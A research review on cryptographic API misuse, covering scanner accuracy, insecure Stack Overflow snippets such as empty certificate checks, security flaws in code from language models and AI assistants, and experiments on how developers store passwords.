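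This one library was the only reason BinSight flagged 50,015 apps, or 56% of those with a violation in 2016. Without it, the share of apps with a violation would fall from 92% to about 40%. The true share of apps with a harmful mistake could be lower still, since the researchers examined only a few libraries this closely.

### How often the reports are right

Wickert and colleagues used a scanner called CogniCrypt, which has a list of secure ways to use each function and reports any other use. They drew a random sample of 157 misuse reports, and at least two researchers reviewed each one. The reviewers couldn't decide about 31 of them, often because they couldn't find the supposed mistake at the reported location.

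Of the other 126 reports, they judged 93 (74%) to be correct. They counted 35 as false, which brings the total to two more than 126, but the discrepancy barely affects the proportions. About half of the false reports came from errors in the list of secure uses. In one case, somebody had misspelled the name of a recommended padding method, OAEP, as "OEAP", so CogniCrypt flagged programs that used the correct name. Earlier evaluations had assumed that the list was correct and found that 85% to 94% of reports were right. On the same assumption, 84% of the reports in this sample would be right.

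Even a correct report may not be worth acting on. Twenty-two of the 93 concerned programs that held a secret in an ordinary text string, which stays in memory longer than necessary. An attacker needs access to the running system to exploit this, and other libraries often require the secret as a string anyway. Thirteen reports in the sample concerned mistakes that developers made on purpose, for example to test their own scanner. Only two of the 93 concerned hard-coded login details.

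The researchers reported 55 misuses to the projects' maintainers and received replies to 22 of the reports. One project fixed the problem. Fifteen said they saw no need to act, for instance because they used MD5 only to generate test data or didn't ship the affected component to customers. These replies aren't independent evidence that the code was safe, since maintainers have a reason to avoid extra work. One project replied that it ignores misuse in the libraries it depends on.

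### What the scanners miss

Scanners also miss mistakes, which a count of false reports does not measure. To find out how many, Ami and colleagues collected 105 kinds of misuse from 20 years of publications, wrote software to generate variations, and planted 20,303 of them in 13 Android apps and four parts of a large Java program. The nine scanners they tested missed an average of 7,540 of these mistakes, or 37%.

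The researchers examined a sample of the misses and found 19 previously undocumented flaws in the scanners, some of them very simple. Java accepts the name of the outdated cipher DES in capitals or lower case, but CryptoGuard recognised only the capitals. Another scanner missed the cipher if the program first stored its name in a variable. CryptoGuard also skipped any code whose package name contained "android." or ended in "android", so it ignored the LinkedIn app and the password manager LastPass.

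Ami and colleagues chose the planted mistakes to be varied and sometimes awkward, so the 37% isn't an estimate of how much misuse scanners miss in real apps. In one, the program writes "DE$S" and then removes the dollar sign, which few developers would do by accident. They included such cases because some developers may want to get past a scanner, such as a contractor who has to pass a check and would rather hide a problem than fix it. But they also found real examples of several of the flaws. For instance, Google's media player ExoPlayer generated IVs with a predictable random number generator until 2019.

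False alarms and misses don't cancel out predictably, so a scan can overcount violations of one rule and undercount violations of another. Still, the scans show that mistakes such as using ECB mode and constant keys were widespread in published Android apps.

### From a violation to an attack

Whether an attacker can exploit a mistake depends on what else protects the data. Egele and colleagues examined a game with 50 to 100 million installations that encrypted its messages to a social gaming service with DES, in ECB mode, under a constant key. The app sent these messages over an unencrypted connection. The researchers recorded the traffic from their own phone and decrypted it with the key CryptoLint had found. Anyone who could listen to another player's connection could have done the same.

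A scanner would report the same constant-key violation in Google's advertising library. But Muslukhov and colleagues found that this library sent the location it had encrypted with that key over HTTPS, which encrypts the whole connection. Someone listening on the network would have to break HTTPS first, so the constant key made no difference to them.

Large scans rarely include this kind of check because someone has to reverse-engineer each app. Piccolboni and colleagues did it for 28 of their 1,780 apps. Wickert and colleagues instead rated each type of mistake by what it can lead to in general, without trying to attack the programs. They rated 43% of the misuses in their scan as high severity.

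Scans are even weaker evidence of what developers understood. Egele and colleagues' scanner gives the same result for a developer who thinks ECB is secure and one who never learned that the library had chosen ECB. They nevertheless took the scale of misuse as a sign of widespread misunderstanding.

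## Code copied from Stack Overflow and from language models

A scan can find ECB mode in an app without showing where the code came from. Programmers often copy code from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site where people post short pieces of code (snippets), and many now get code from language models too. Either way, a developer can add encryption or a certificate check to a program without choosing the mode, the key or the settings.

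### Tracing snippets into Android apps

The study in which Fischer and colleagues explained the harmless RSA labels was mainly an attempt to measure how much insecure code passes from Stack Overflow into apps. They worked in four steps:

1. They downloaded all Stack Overflow posts up to March 2016 and extracted the snippets in Android threads that called a security library. This gave 4,019 snippets, including some duplicates.
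2. Two reviewers labelled the 1,360 distinct snippets from answers as secure or insecure, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 420 to be insecure.
3. They trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on all 3,834 distinct snippets, from questions as well as answers. It classed 1,161 (30%) as insecure.
4. They searched 1,305,820 free apps from Google Play for code that matched a snippet.

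The reviewers labelled a snippet insecure only if it had an obvious fault, such as a constant key. One snippet used the key "MyDifficultPassw", presumably cut to 16 characters because AES accepts a 16-byte key. The reviewers labelled a snippet secure if its security depended on a value the developer had to supply.

The classifier used only the words in a snippet, giving more weight to words that few other snippets contained. It did not analyze what the code did. In the best of five test runs, on 272 snippets with known labels, it found 65 of the 84 insecure ones and wrongly flagged 7 of the 188 secure ones.

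To find matches, the researchers translated snippets and apps into a common form and counted the instructions of each type, and the links between them, in each stretch of code. If X and Y are the two lists of counts, their similarity is

J = Σ min(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) / Σ max(Xᵢ, Yᵢ)

For example, the lists (10, 5, 5) and (10, 5, 6) have a similarity of 20/21, or about 0.95, and a match needed at least 0.91. The app's code also had to contain every constant in the snippet and the name of every security function it called. The comparison would therefore miss a developer who copied a snippet but replaced its hard-coded key with another.

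The search found snippets in 200,672 apps, or 15.4% of the total. Of these apps, 196,403 (97.9%) contained at least one insecure snippet. Most of the insecure code concerned TLS, the protocol that encrypts HTTPS connections. An insecure TLS snippet appeared in 183,268 apps, and a secure one in only 441. The most common insecure snippet for encrypting data used AES in ECB mode and appeared in 18,000 apps.

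### The empty certificate check

One insecure snippet appeared in 180,388 apps, which is 92% of those with any insecure snippet. The other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941 apps, or 3.4% of all the apps scanned.

The snippet replaces Java's certificate check with one that does nothing. Its central line looks like this:

```
public void checkServerTrusted(X509Certificate[] chain, String authType) {}
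```

Java calls this function with the server's certificates, and the function should raise an error if it can't trace them to a trusted authority. The braces at the end are empty, so it never raises an error and the app accepts certificates from anyone, including someone intercepting traffic on café wifi.

The matching method also could not handle empty functions, because they contain no instructions to count. Fischer and colleagues instead looked for empty functions named `checkServerTrusted`, `checkClientTrusted` and `getAcceptedIssuers`. But Java requires these three names in any custom certificate check of this type. An app would therefore match the snippet even if its developer wrote the empty check from scratch, copied it from a tutorial or included a library that contained it. The count of 180,388 is good evidence of how many apps contained a check that accepts every certificate,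 but weak evidence of how many developers copied it from Stack Overflow.

The other matches don't show which way the code was copied either. Of the 200,672 apps, 198,347 matched a snippet from a question, and only 40,786 matched one from an answer. People who post code in a question usually have that code already, and may have taken it from somewhere else.

Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that the matching code in apps and posts could have come from a third source. They consider this unlikely because Stack Overflow is so popular, and because the snippets found in the most apps also had more views. The second reason is weaker, since a common problem would bring many readers to a post and lead many developers to write similar code.

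The method also missed some real copies. About a third of the question snippets and 15% of the answer snippets were too incomplete or garbled to process.

### Votes and reputation

An empty certificate check spreads easily because it solves the problem that sent the developer to Stack Overflow. A program fails to connect to a server, often a test server with a self-signed certificate, and shows an error. The developer pastes in the snippet and the program connects. Every custom certificate check of this type was empty in the answers that Fischer and colleagues labelled by hand.

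Other users could in principle warn the developer about such answers by voting them down. Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, tested whether votes and other signals on the site distinguish secure answers from insecure ones. They hand-labelled security code that appeared on Stack Overflow at least twice in nearly the same form. Of the 1,429 answers containing such code, 644 (45%) were insecure. Repeated code tends to be in threads with more views, so the sample represents popular answers better than typical ones.

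Answers about TLS were the worst, with 355 of 505 (70%) insecure. That figure includes answers that allowed outdated versions of TLS as well as those that turned off certificate checks. Public-key encryption was the best category, with 94% of answers secure. Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Meng and others, who read 503 threads on Java security and found answers that recommended insecure uses of TLS.

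Insecure answers had an average score of 14, against 5 for secure ones, but the scores did not differ beyond chance in a test that compares their ranks (p = 0.97). A few very popular insecure answers probably raised the average. A reader can therefore tell almost nothing about an answer's security from its score.

The green tick that marks an accepted answer is no better a guide to security. Of the 536 accepted answers, 239 (45%) were insecure, the same share as in the whole sample. Reputation points are a slightly better guide. Users with at least 20,000 points, whom the site calls trusted, wrote 208 of the answers, and 71 of these (34%) were insecure. For everyone else the share works out at 47%. (The paper's introduction gives different figures for trusted users, 26 of 72.) Users can earn points on any subject, so a high total may reflect expertise outside security.

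One trusted user, with 27,700 points, answered two people who wanted help with AES. One had asked about ECB mode and got working code with no mention that ECB leaves repetition in the data visible. The other had asked about CFB, which hides repetition, and got nearly identical code with the mode changed.

The points system also rewards repetition. An answer earns its author ten points for each upvote, and 109 users in the sample had posted the same code under more than one question. The largest group of insecure copies was 32 answers that switched off certificate checking in nearly the same way. Askers accepted 13 of them. One answer warned against using the code in production, and six had comments about the vulnerability, but the other 25 had no warning.

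Warnings may not stop developers from copying a snippet. Fischer and colleagues found that snippets with security warnings in the comments appeared in more apps than snippets without them, and the empty certificate check had such warnings too. Popular snippets attract both more comments and more use, so this doesn't mean that warnings encourage copying.

### Search rankings

Developers often reach Stack Overflow through Google, so the order of search results affects which answers they see. In *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security*, Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021) asked 192 developers to search for help with choosing an AES mode, an IV and a key, and the developers entered 274 different queries. The researchers labelled a Stack Overflow page insecure if its top answer contained insecure code.

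Researchers estimated a 23% chance that one of the top three Google results led to an insecure page, compared with 9% for a secure page. The top three results received 79% of the clicks. Insecure pages also outnumbered secure ones in the researchers' collection, but only by 2,057 to 1,671, a much smaller gap than in the top three results. Google's order closely followed the votes on the top answers, and those votes don't reflect security.

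These percentages cover only Stack Overflow pages with code that the researchers had already labelled, about one in ten of the first-page results. The other results included the official Java documentation, which received 26% of the clicks.

The researchers then built a version of the search engine that ranked secure pages higher and insecure ones lower, and tested it in a programming experiment with 218 developers. Those who used the new ranking did not write significantly more secure code overall, but they did better the more they searched.

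### Edits to old posts

Stack Overflow users can edit old posts, so insecure answers might be corrected over time. For his doctoral dissertation, *Impact of Knowledge-Sharing Platforms on Software Security and Academic Research*, Jallow (2025) repeated six studies of Stack Overflow code with newer data. He couldn't rerun the 2017 study by Fischer's team because they had not published their classifier and one of their other tools no longer worked. Instead, he took their labelled snippets, found the original posts for 2,370 of them, and tracked the edits from March 2016 to September 2023.

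Fischer's team had labelled 687 of these snippets insecure, and users fixed nine of them in seven years. One fix replaced a 1,024-bit RSA key with a 2,048-bit one. Most edits to the 2,370 snippets were cosmetic, such as changes to formatting or variable names. Jallow suggests that few users know enough about cryptography to notice and correct these faults.

Users had meanwhile posted 24,777 new answers under Java and Android tags related to cryptography, nearly doubling the total. Jallow therefore thinks the number of insecure snippets has grown, but without the classifier he couldn't tell whether their share has changed.

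Some of the other replications gave very different results, though the edits don't always explain why. One original study reported that 91% of the posts flagged by its tool, Dicos, were insecure. Jallow repeated the study with newer data and found that only 11% were, a drop he attributes to changes on Stack Overflow. But when he ran the published tool on the original data, it flagged 26,550 posts instead of the reported 12,458, so faults in the published code may explain part of the drop.

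A study of Python answers found 564 snippets with an insecure cipher in 2018, and Jallow found 356 four years later. The share with an insecure cipher still rose, because the number of snippets that met the study's criteria fell by more than half.

Correcting a Stack Overflow post doesn't update the programs that already contain its code. Jallow found thousands of outdated copies of Stack Overflow snippets in more than 11,000 GitHub projects, and some of the revisions missing from these copies had fixed security faults.

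### Misuse in code from language models

Language models learn to program partly from public code, which contains both correct and insecure uses of cryptography. *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (Lu, Spero and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's older Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct misuse Java's security functions. The 12 tasks included encrypting data, deriving a key from a password and checking a server's hostname. They came from an earlier study, which had found misuse in about 70% of ChatGPT's programs.

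Each task had three wordings, and each model wrote 30 programs for each wording, or 1,080 in all. The basic prompt described the task without asking for security. The researchers called a program valid if it used the Java functions the task required and compiled, after small repairs if needed, such as adding a missing import. They checked valid programs for 13 known kinds of misuse.

GPT-5.5 produced 1,019 valid programs, and 373 of these (36.6%) contained misuse. Llama produced 973, and 569 (58.5%) contained misuse. Every valid program from Llama failed on six of the 12 tasks:

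- encrypting data with a secret key
- computing a message authentication code, which detects tampering
- deriving a key from a password
- opening a TLS connection
- verifying a hostname
- validating a certificate.

GPT-5.5 performed worst at deriving keys, storing keys and opening TLS connections. Neither model's programs contained any detected misuse of public-key encryption or digital signatures.

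On Stack Overflow, too, TLS answers were the least secure and public-key encryption answers were the most secure. The models may have learned this pattern from public code, but the tasks may also explain it. Lu and colleagues point out that the difficult tasks require several security decisions that the prompt doesn't mention, such as what salt and iteration count to use and how to handle the password.

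The task format may also have raised the counts. The prompt asked for a complete program with a main function to test it, and a program that demonstrates key derivation needs a password from somewhere. The researchers counted a constant password as misuse, although a developer might replace it before using the code.

All these figures count only detected misuse. Lu and colleagues used CryptoGuard, a scanner that missed many planted mistakes in the tests by Ami's team. The first author also reviewed every valid program, initially without seeing the scanner's results. This review should have caught some of the scanner's errors, but nobody else checked the author's judgments. A program without any of the 13 kinds of misuse can still be insecure in other ways.

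The models also had only one attempt at each program, and the researchers turned off GPT-5.5's reasoning. The results don't show how secure code would be if a coding agent could run it, read the errors and revise it.

### What instructions and documents changed

Lu and colleagues repeated the tasks with extra material in the prompt. One version added a short instruction to act as a senior engineer, write secure, modern code and avoid outdated algorithms. Others added five passages that a search program picked from a collection of 2,954 passages of official documentation, security guidance, code examples and descriptions of common misuse. The table shows the share of valid programs with detected misuse. Every row from the fourth on uses the same search program, which matches passages by meaning. In each of the last four rows, the program searches only one kind of source.

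| Added to the prompt | GPT-5.5 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.6% | 58.5% |
| Security instruction | 17.7% | 53.3% |
| Passages found by keyword search | 13.2% | 50.6% |
| Passages from the whole collection | 14.2% | 27.8% |
| Reference documentation only | 23.1% | 45.7% |
| Official developer guides only | 14.0% | 39.4% |
| Code examples only | 10.5% | 21.4% |
| Descriptions of misuse only | 0.0% | 29.5% |

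The security instruction contained no facts about salts or IVs, yet it halved the rate for GPT-5.5, so in many of the tasks GPT-5.5 could produce secure code but didn't do so by default. The instruction made little difference to Llama, which improved much more when given relevant passages.

Reference documentation, which describes what each function does, helped both models less than complete examples did. The differences between kinds of source are uncertain because there were only 12 tasks and results varied widely across tasks. Of the four single-source conditions, only the descriptions of misuse gave GPT-5.5 a clear improvement over the whole collection.

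GPT-5.5's score of zero across 1,016 valid programs is less impressive than it looks, because the descriptions in its prompt came from the same list of misuse types that the researchers used to check the programs. Each description explained a mistake, its consequence for security and how to avoid it. Lu and colleagues did not test the rules without the explanations, so their results can't show whether the reasons helped the model or the rules alone would have been enough.

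## Experiments on where developers look for help

To test whether Stack Overflow makes apps less secure, researchers have to control which sources each developer can use. Finding the same code in an app and on the site isn't enough, because the developer might have written something just as bad without it. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) describe an experiment that controlled developers' sources, which they first published in 2016 as *You Get Where You're Looking for*.

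### Four sources and four Android tasks

The researchers recruited 54 people who had taken a course in Android development or had at least a year's experience of it. One group could use only Stack Overflow, another only the official Android documentation, and a third only two books, one of them about Android security. The rest could use any website as well as the books.

Everyone worked on the same unfinished app, which tracked how much time its user spent in different places. They had 20 to 30 minutes for each of four tasks. Every task had both secure and insecure solutions that worked, and the researchers checked beforehand that each source contained a secure one.

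| Task | A secure solution | An insecure solution |
|---|---|---|
| Switch a connection to HTTPS when the server's certificate names a different host | Make an exception for that one mismatch | Accept any certificate |
| Let the developer's other apps use a service in this one | Require the developer's signature | Open the service to all apps |
| Save the user's login name and password on the phone | Store them where only this app can read them | Store them where other apps can read them |
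| Make a button call customer support | Open the phone's dialler with the number filled in | Request permission to make calls |

Only the HTTPS task involves a cryptographic rule of the kind scanners check. The instructions did not mention security, though words like "HTTPS" and "password" hinted at it.

| Permitted source | Working solutions | Secure | Insecure | Secure share of working solutions |
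|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 | 17 | 51% |
| Books | 37 | 27 | 10 | 73% |
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 | 3 | 86% |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 | 10 | 66% |

Participants with Stack Overflow completed 67% of their tasks, those with books 66%, and those with the official documentation 40%. Working solutions were significantly less likely to be secure in the Stack Overflow group than in the documentation group (p = 0.005) or the book group (p = 0.01). The difference between the Stack Overflow group and the free-choice group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

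The last column excludes tasks that participants failed to complete. The Stack Overflow and documentation groups each produced 18 secure working solutions, but the Stack Overflow group also produced 17 insecure ones, compared with three from the documentation group. Access to Stack Overflow therefore seems to have helped participants finish tasks they would otherwise have left unfinished, but with insecure solutions.

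The share of attempted tasks that the Stack Overflow group solved securely is slightly uncertain because Acar and colleagues report the group's size inconsistently. They mention 14 participants, but they also count 35 solutions as 67% of the group's tasks, which is correct only if there were 13. The group solved 35% of its tasks securely if it had 13 members and 32% if it had 14. The documentation group, which had 13 members, also solved 35% securely. The 14 participants with books did best, at 48%.

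Whether the documentation group's result is better depends on what developers do after a failed attempt. An unfinished feature can't leak passwords, but a developer at work will rarely give up after half an hour. They will probably look for help elsewhere, as the free-choice group did.

### What participants did as time ran out

All the free-choice participants began with a Google search and opened at least one page of the official documentation. For most, official documentation made up between 50% and 85% of the pages they visited, excluding Google search pages. Yet their results were closer to those of the Stack Overflow group. Acar and colleagues observed that the free-choice participants read the official pages for a while and then, as the time limit approached, often pasted in a snippet from Stack Overflow.

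Participants who had only the documentation or the books could often explain what a secure solution required, and some outlined it in writing, but they couldn't turn it into working Android code. Some participants with Stack Overflow found code but didn't understand it. One scrolled through snippets and complained that nobody explained them.

Some participants knew that the code they pasted was insecure. One said "I know this is a very bad idea" and used the snippet anyway. This participant recognised the danger, so this was not rote compliance. However, people may take more risks with an app that nobody will use.

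Participants visited 139 Stack Overflow threads, and 41 were relevant to the tasks. Twenty of those 41 contained code that could be pasted straight into an app. Ten had only insecure code, seven had only secure code, and three had both. Only three of the ten insecure threads discussed the security implications.

The researchers asked participants to think aloud, and in 79% of tasks the participants never mentioned security. In interviews afterwards, they said they had considered it in 60% of tasks, but being asked about it may have prompted some of these answers. Only four participants typed "secure" or "security" into a search.

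The 14 participants who worked or had recently worked as programmers completed a median of three tasks, compared with two for the others, but their solutions were no more likely to be secure, with a median of 67% secure for both. Only two of these programmers were in the documentation group and three in the Stack Overflow group, too few to tell whether professionals respond differently to a particular source. Of all 54 participants, 89% were full- or part-time students.

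### Adding warnings to Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow could steer developers towards its more secure answers. In *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!*, Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to recognise insecure cryptographic code and the purpose it served. They found a secure alternative on the site for 6,402 of 6,442 insecure pieces of code.

The researchers then built a modified version of Stack Overflow that put a warning on each insecure snippet, explained the faulty line, and linked to secure snippets for the same purpose. If a user copied insecure code, the rest of the page blurred and a reminder appeared. Snippets without known faults had a green box and a tick.

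The researchers tested the modified site on 27 students, some of whom also programmed professionally. They gave 16 students the modified site and 11 the ordinary one, and did not mention security. Everyone had an hour for five short Java tasks. Those using the modified site wrote significantly more secure code overall, and there was no significant difference in how often the two groups' code worked.

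The improvement was largest for two tasks. When participants created an encryption key, 85% of the solutions from the modified site were secure, compared with 40% from the ordinary one. When they made a program accept only one particular server's certificate, the figures were 77% and 33%. For choosing a cipher, most solutions were secure in both groups (87% and 82%). The percentages for the modified site are based on only 13 to 15 solutions per task.

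The modified site helped less with initialisation vectors, where 46% of solutions were secure, and with choosing a TLS version, where 38% were. Neither result was significantly better than with the ordinary site. All the insecure TLS solutions came from snippets that the site had clearly marked as insecure.

Some of the insecure IVs came from snippets that the classifier had wrongly recommended. In the other cases, participants combined two snippets that were each secure. They took the IV-creating line from one snippet and an empty array from the other snippet, which had nothing to do with IVs. A new array in Java contains only zeros, so the program used the same IV every time. These participants had followed the site's advice without knowing that an IV must change. A label on each snippet can't prevent this, because the fault only appears when someone combines the snippets.

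The warnings did not change what participants copied, which in both groups was about 27 insecure snippets for every 100 secure ones. But participants with the modified site more often discarded the insecure code instead of pasting it into their programs. Fischer and colleagues think the reminder was probably responsible, but they can't separate the effects of the changes because they tested them all together. Participants clicked on the suggested alternatives only 22 times.

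### Early experiments with AI assistants

An AI assistant can give a developer code for the exact task, without the comments and competing answers that surround a Stack Overflow snippet. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) studied 47 people, most of them students. They gave 33 of them an assistant based on Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and the other 14 worked without one. Both groups could search the web and knew that the problems were related to security.

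The table shows the share of participants in each group who gave a secure answer.

| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text (C) | 21% | 14% |

In the encryption task, participants with the assistant were more likely to use trivial ciphers, such as ones that replace each letter with another. One participant in the signing task got code from the assistant, fixed a missing import, wrote tests, and submitted the code when it passed. The tests checked only whether the code worked, so they did not reveal that it was insecure.

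The evidence is weaker than Perry and colleagues suggest when they conclude that people with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code. The control group was so small that 43% of it was six people. Some differences within single tasks were significant, but when the researchers combined all five tasks and adjusted for experience and training, the effect of the assistant narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056).

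Participants with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, in every task. Those who trusted it more tended to get worse results. In the file-opening task, people with insecure answers rated their trust in the assistant to write secure code at 4.0 out of 5, compared with 1.5 among those with secure answers. This doesn't show that trust caused the mistakes, because people who already knew what to look for may have trusted the assistant less.

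*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews other early experiments that gave different results. In one, 58 students wrote a shopping list program in C, and those with a Codex model produced at most 10% more security bugs than those without it. In another, with 25 students and professionals, GitHub's assistant Copilot was associated with more secure solutions to a harder problem but made no difference on an easier one.

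### Larger and more recent experiments

Jost and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 159 developers hired through the freelancing site Upwork. Participants used the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. The researchers gave them two days to write part of a web application in Python, including registration and login, and told them to pay attention to security. They then scored each program out of five, with one point for storing passwords securely and one for avoiding each of four common web vulnerabilities.

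Security scores did not differ significantly between the three groups. Participants trusted the free and paid versions of Gemini about equally. More experienced programmers wrote more secure code, and using Gemini did not fully make up for a lack of experience.

The researchers chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one. They also couldn't watch the participants, who worked on their own computers. They excluded seven people from the group without AI for using it anyway, and others may have used it too without admitting it, which would make the groups look more alike.

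For *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) hired 44 professional developers and recorded their screens. Each developer did one task with Copilot, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, and another without AI. One task was to open a TLS connection in Java. The other was to let a desktop program count a user's unread Gmail messages through OAuth, a protocol that gives a program limited access to an account without the account's password. The researchers told participants that they would assess security.

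Everyone completed the TLS task, taking an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without. For the OAuth task, 20 of 22 participants produced working code with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without.

None of the programs was fully secure, with or without Copilot. Every TLS program lacked a hostname check. Every OAuth program stored the application's secret unprotected and left out PKCE, a safeguard that helps the server check that the program using a login code is the one that requested it. Copilot therefore doubled the number of working but insecure OAuth programs, but it did not make each program more likely to be insecure. Stack Overflow had a similar effect in the 2016 experiment, although some of the working solutions in that experiment were secure.

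Because everyone failed, the overall result can't show whether Copilot helped or harmed security. The number of participants who made each mistake hardly differed between the groups. In the TLS task, 18 participants with Copilot and 19 without either chose an outdated protocol version or didn't specify one. The researchers counted not specifying a version as a mistake because the default might be insecure. One participant with Copilot and two without accepted all certificates. The researchers had installed the test server's certificate on every machine, so participants didn't get the connection error that leads many developers to turn off certificate checking.

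Most participants were nevertheless confident. After each task, they rated the statement "I believe that I solved this task securely", and disagreed in only 11 of 88 cases. Three of these cases came from participants with Copilot and eight from those without, but the difference was not significant. Perry and colleagues associated overconfidence with using an assistant, but here it was common among participants who didn't have one.

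### Asking the assistant about security

Only seven of the 44 participants mentioned security in their prompts to Copilot, and five of those had copied the wording from the task description. One of the other two told Copilot to act as a security expert. Copilot first wrote code that accepted every certificate, with a note to replace that part before real use. When the participant asked it to double-check the security, Copilot restored the normal certificate check. The other participant asked for a security review, received several recommendations and submitted the program without acting on them.

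Some developers now leave most of their thinking about security until they review the code. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes this shift, drawing on interviews and observed coding sessions with 15 professional engineers who used AI. The engineers' experience did not reliably predict how well they handled security in the sessions. Because the study was small and had no comparison group working without AI, it is better evidence of how the shift happens than of how common it is.

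To test how much a general request for a review would achieve, Mousavi and colleagues reopened 38 of the participants' chats and asked Copilot to improve the code "based on security best practices". Copilot corrected the TLS version in 13 of 14 programs and added the missing hostname check in 42% of those that lacked it. For the OAuth programs, it advised storing secrets and tokens more safely but never mentioned PKCE. A developer who relied on that review would have noticed the omission only if they already knew about PKCE.

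GPT-4o is considerably older than models such as GPT-5.5, which might catch more in a review, but these experiments didn't test them.

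## Experiments on storing passwords

In several of these experiments, researchers told participants that security mattered, but clients and employers who know little about technology rarely mention it and usually just ask for a login page that works. From 2017 to 2020, a group at the University of Bonn published experiments comparing what developers do with and without instructions about security. Students, freelancers and company developers wrote the code that registers a new user on a website. The researchers explicitly told some of them to store the passwords securely, which is called security prompting, and gave the others no such instruction.

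### Twenty students

In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues paid 20 computer science students €100 each to spend up to eight hours in a lab. The students imagined they were on a team building a social network for their university, and wrote its registration code in Java. They could use any website for help.

The researchers told ten students that the study was about the usability of Java frameworks. They told the other ten its real purpose and asked them to store the passwords securely. Half of each group used JavaServer Faces (JSF), which has no ready-made function for hashing passwords. The other half used Spring, which has one that uses bcrypt, a deliberately slow method, and adds a random salt. A developer who doesn't call Spring's function can still store passwords exactly as users typed them.

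The researchers scored each program out of seven, with one point for each of these features:

- a hash
- a salt
- a hash at least 160 bits long
- enough iterations (for PBKDF2, half a point for 1,000 and a full point for 10,000)
- a function that needs a lot of memory
- a randomly generated salt
- a salt at least 32 bits long.

All ten unprompted students stored the passwords in plain text. Seven of the ten prompted students hashed them, but only four of those scored six points. Of the other three, one used PBKDF2 with 1,000 iterations, one used unsalted SHA-256, and one used unsalted MD5. No student scored seven, which required a memory-hard function.

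The students' understanding of hashing did not predict how they stored passwords. In interviews afterwards, all five unprompted students using Spring showed a good understanding of hashing. One prompted student explained hashing and salting properly but had used unsalted MD5 out of habit. Another couldn't explain either correctly but scored six points by calling Spring's function, although the rest of that student's program didn't work. This student seems to have complied by rote, and the result was good because the function's designers had already chosen the method, the salt and the number of iterations.

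Some students had a different threat in mind. One saw no need for hashing because "I assumed that the connection will be a secure connection". HTTPS protects a password on its way to the server, but it doesn't protect the stored password from a thief who copies the database. Others thought secure storage meant making users choose longer passwords. A prompted student said "I'm lazy" to explain storing the passwords in plain text.

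### Twice as many students

*Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) enlarged the sample to 40 students, with 20 in each group. Eighteen of the students came from the first study, so the second isn't a fully independent replication.

Again, no unprompted student stored the passwords securely, though two tried. One of them had working code that hashed the passwords, but accidentally deleted part of it, couldn't repair it and submitted a version without hashing. In the prompted group, 14 students tried and 12 of them at least hashed the passwords. Nine of the 12 scored six points.

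The six prompted students who never tried to store passwords securely blamed technical difficulties, and three of them also failed to get the registration page working. They wanted a working page first, even though security was the stated goal.

Eight of the unprompted students said they had left security out because they didn't know that hashing and salting mattered for storing passwords. Three said they had put functionality first, and two said security wasn't part of the task. Another three had known it was needed but gave no reason for leaving it out. Two believed their passwords were secure although they had done nothing to protect them, and the remaining two had tried to secure theirs. These answers may not be entirely reliable, since some students could have been embarrassed to admit ignorance, and others could have found it easier to claim ignorance than to explain a shortcut.

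Students also overestimated what they would have done without a prompt. Nine of the 14 prompted students who believed their storage was secure said they would have secured it without being asked. Only two of the 20 unprompted students had tried to.

All 12 students who hashed the passwords had copied code from websites, which Naiakshina and colleagues present as a positive effect of copying, in contrast to the studies of Stack Overflow. But their tables show that all 16 students who tried to add security copied code for it, including the four who didn't keep it. The only other student who copied password code used an example that stored passwords in plain text. The comparison is therefore between students who tried to add security and students who didn't, so it can't show whether copying works better than writing the code oneself.

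The copied code was mostly good because the students had found good pages. The exceptions resemble the errors in the Stack Overflow experiments. One student copied an iteration count of 1,000 from a tutorial published in 2013. Another combined code from four pages, including a function that took a salt as an input. The example for that function didn't show how to make a salt, and the student left the salt out.

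### Freelancers who believed the job was real

Of the 28 students in the study who hadn't stored passwords securely, 15 said they would have for a real employer. To test this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues hired developers through Freelancer.com without telling them about the research (*If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, 2019).

In a first trial, a freelancer thought the university social network was somebody's homework. The researchers then invented a start-up with a website for sharing sports photos, and said its developer had just left and they needed someone to finish the registration page. Forty-three freelancers, with a median of six years' experience in Java, completed the job, all using JSF. The researchers offered some €100 and others €200, and explicitly asked 21 of the 43 to store passwords securely.

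If a freelancer delivered a page that stored passwords in plain text, the researchers pointed this out and asked for secure storage. They then accepted almost anything that looked scrambled, as a client who knew nothing about security might. The table shows what the freelancers first delivered, how the 18 who received this request responded, and what everyone had used by the end.

| Storage method | First version, prompted (21) | First version, unprompted (22) | After the reply (18) | Final version (43) |
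|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Base64 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Reversible encryption | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| MD5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Another fast hash | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| bcrypt or PBKDF2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 12 |

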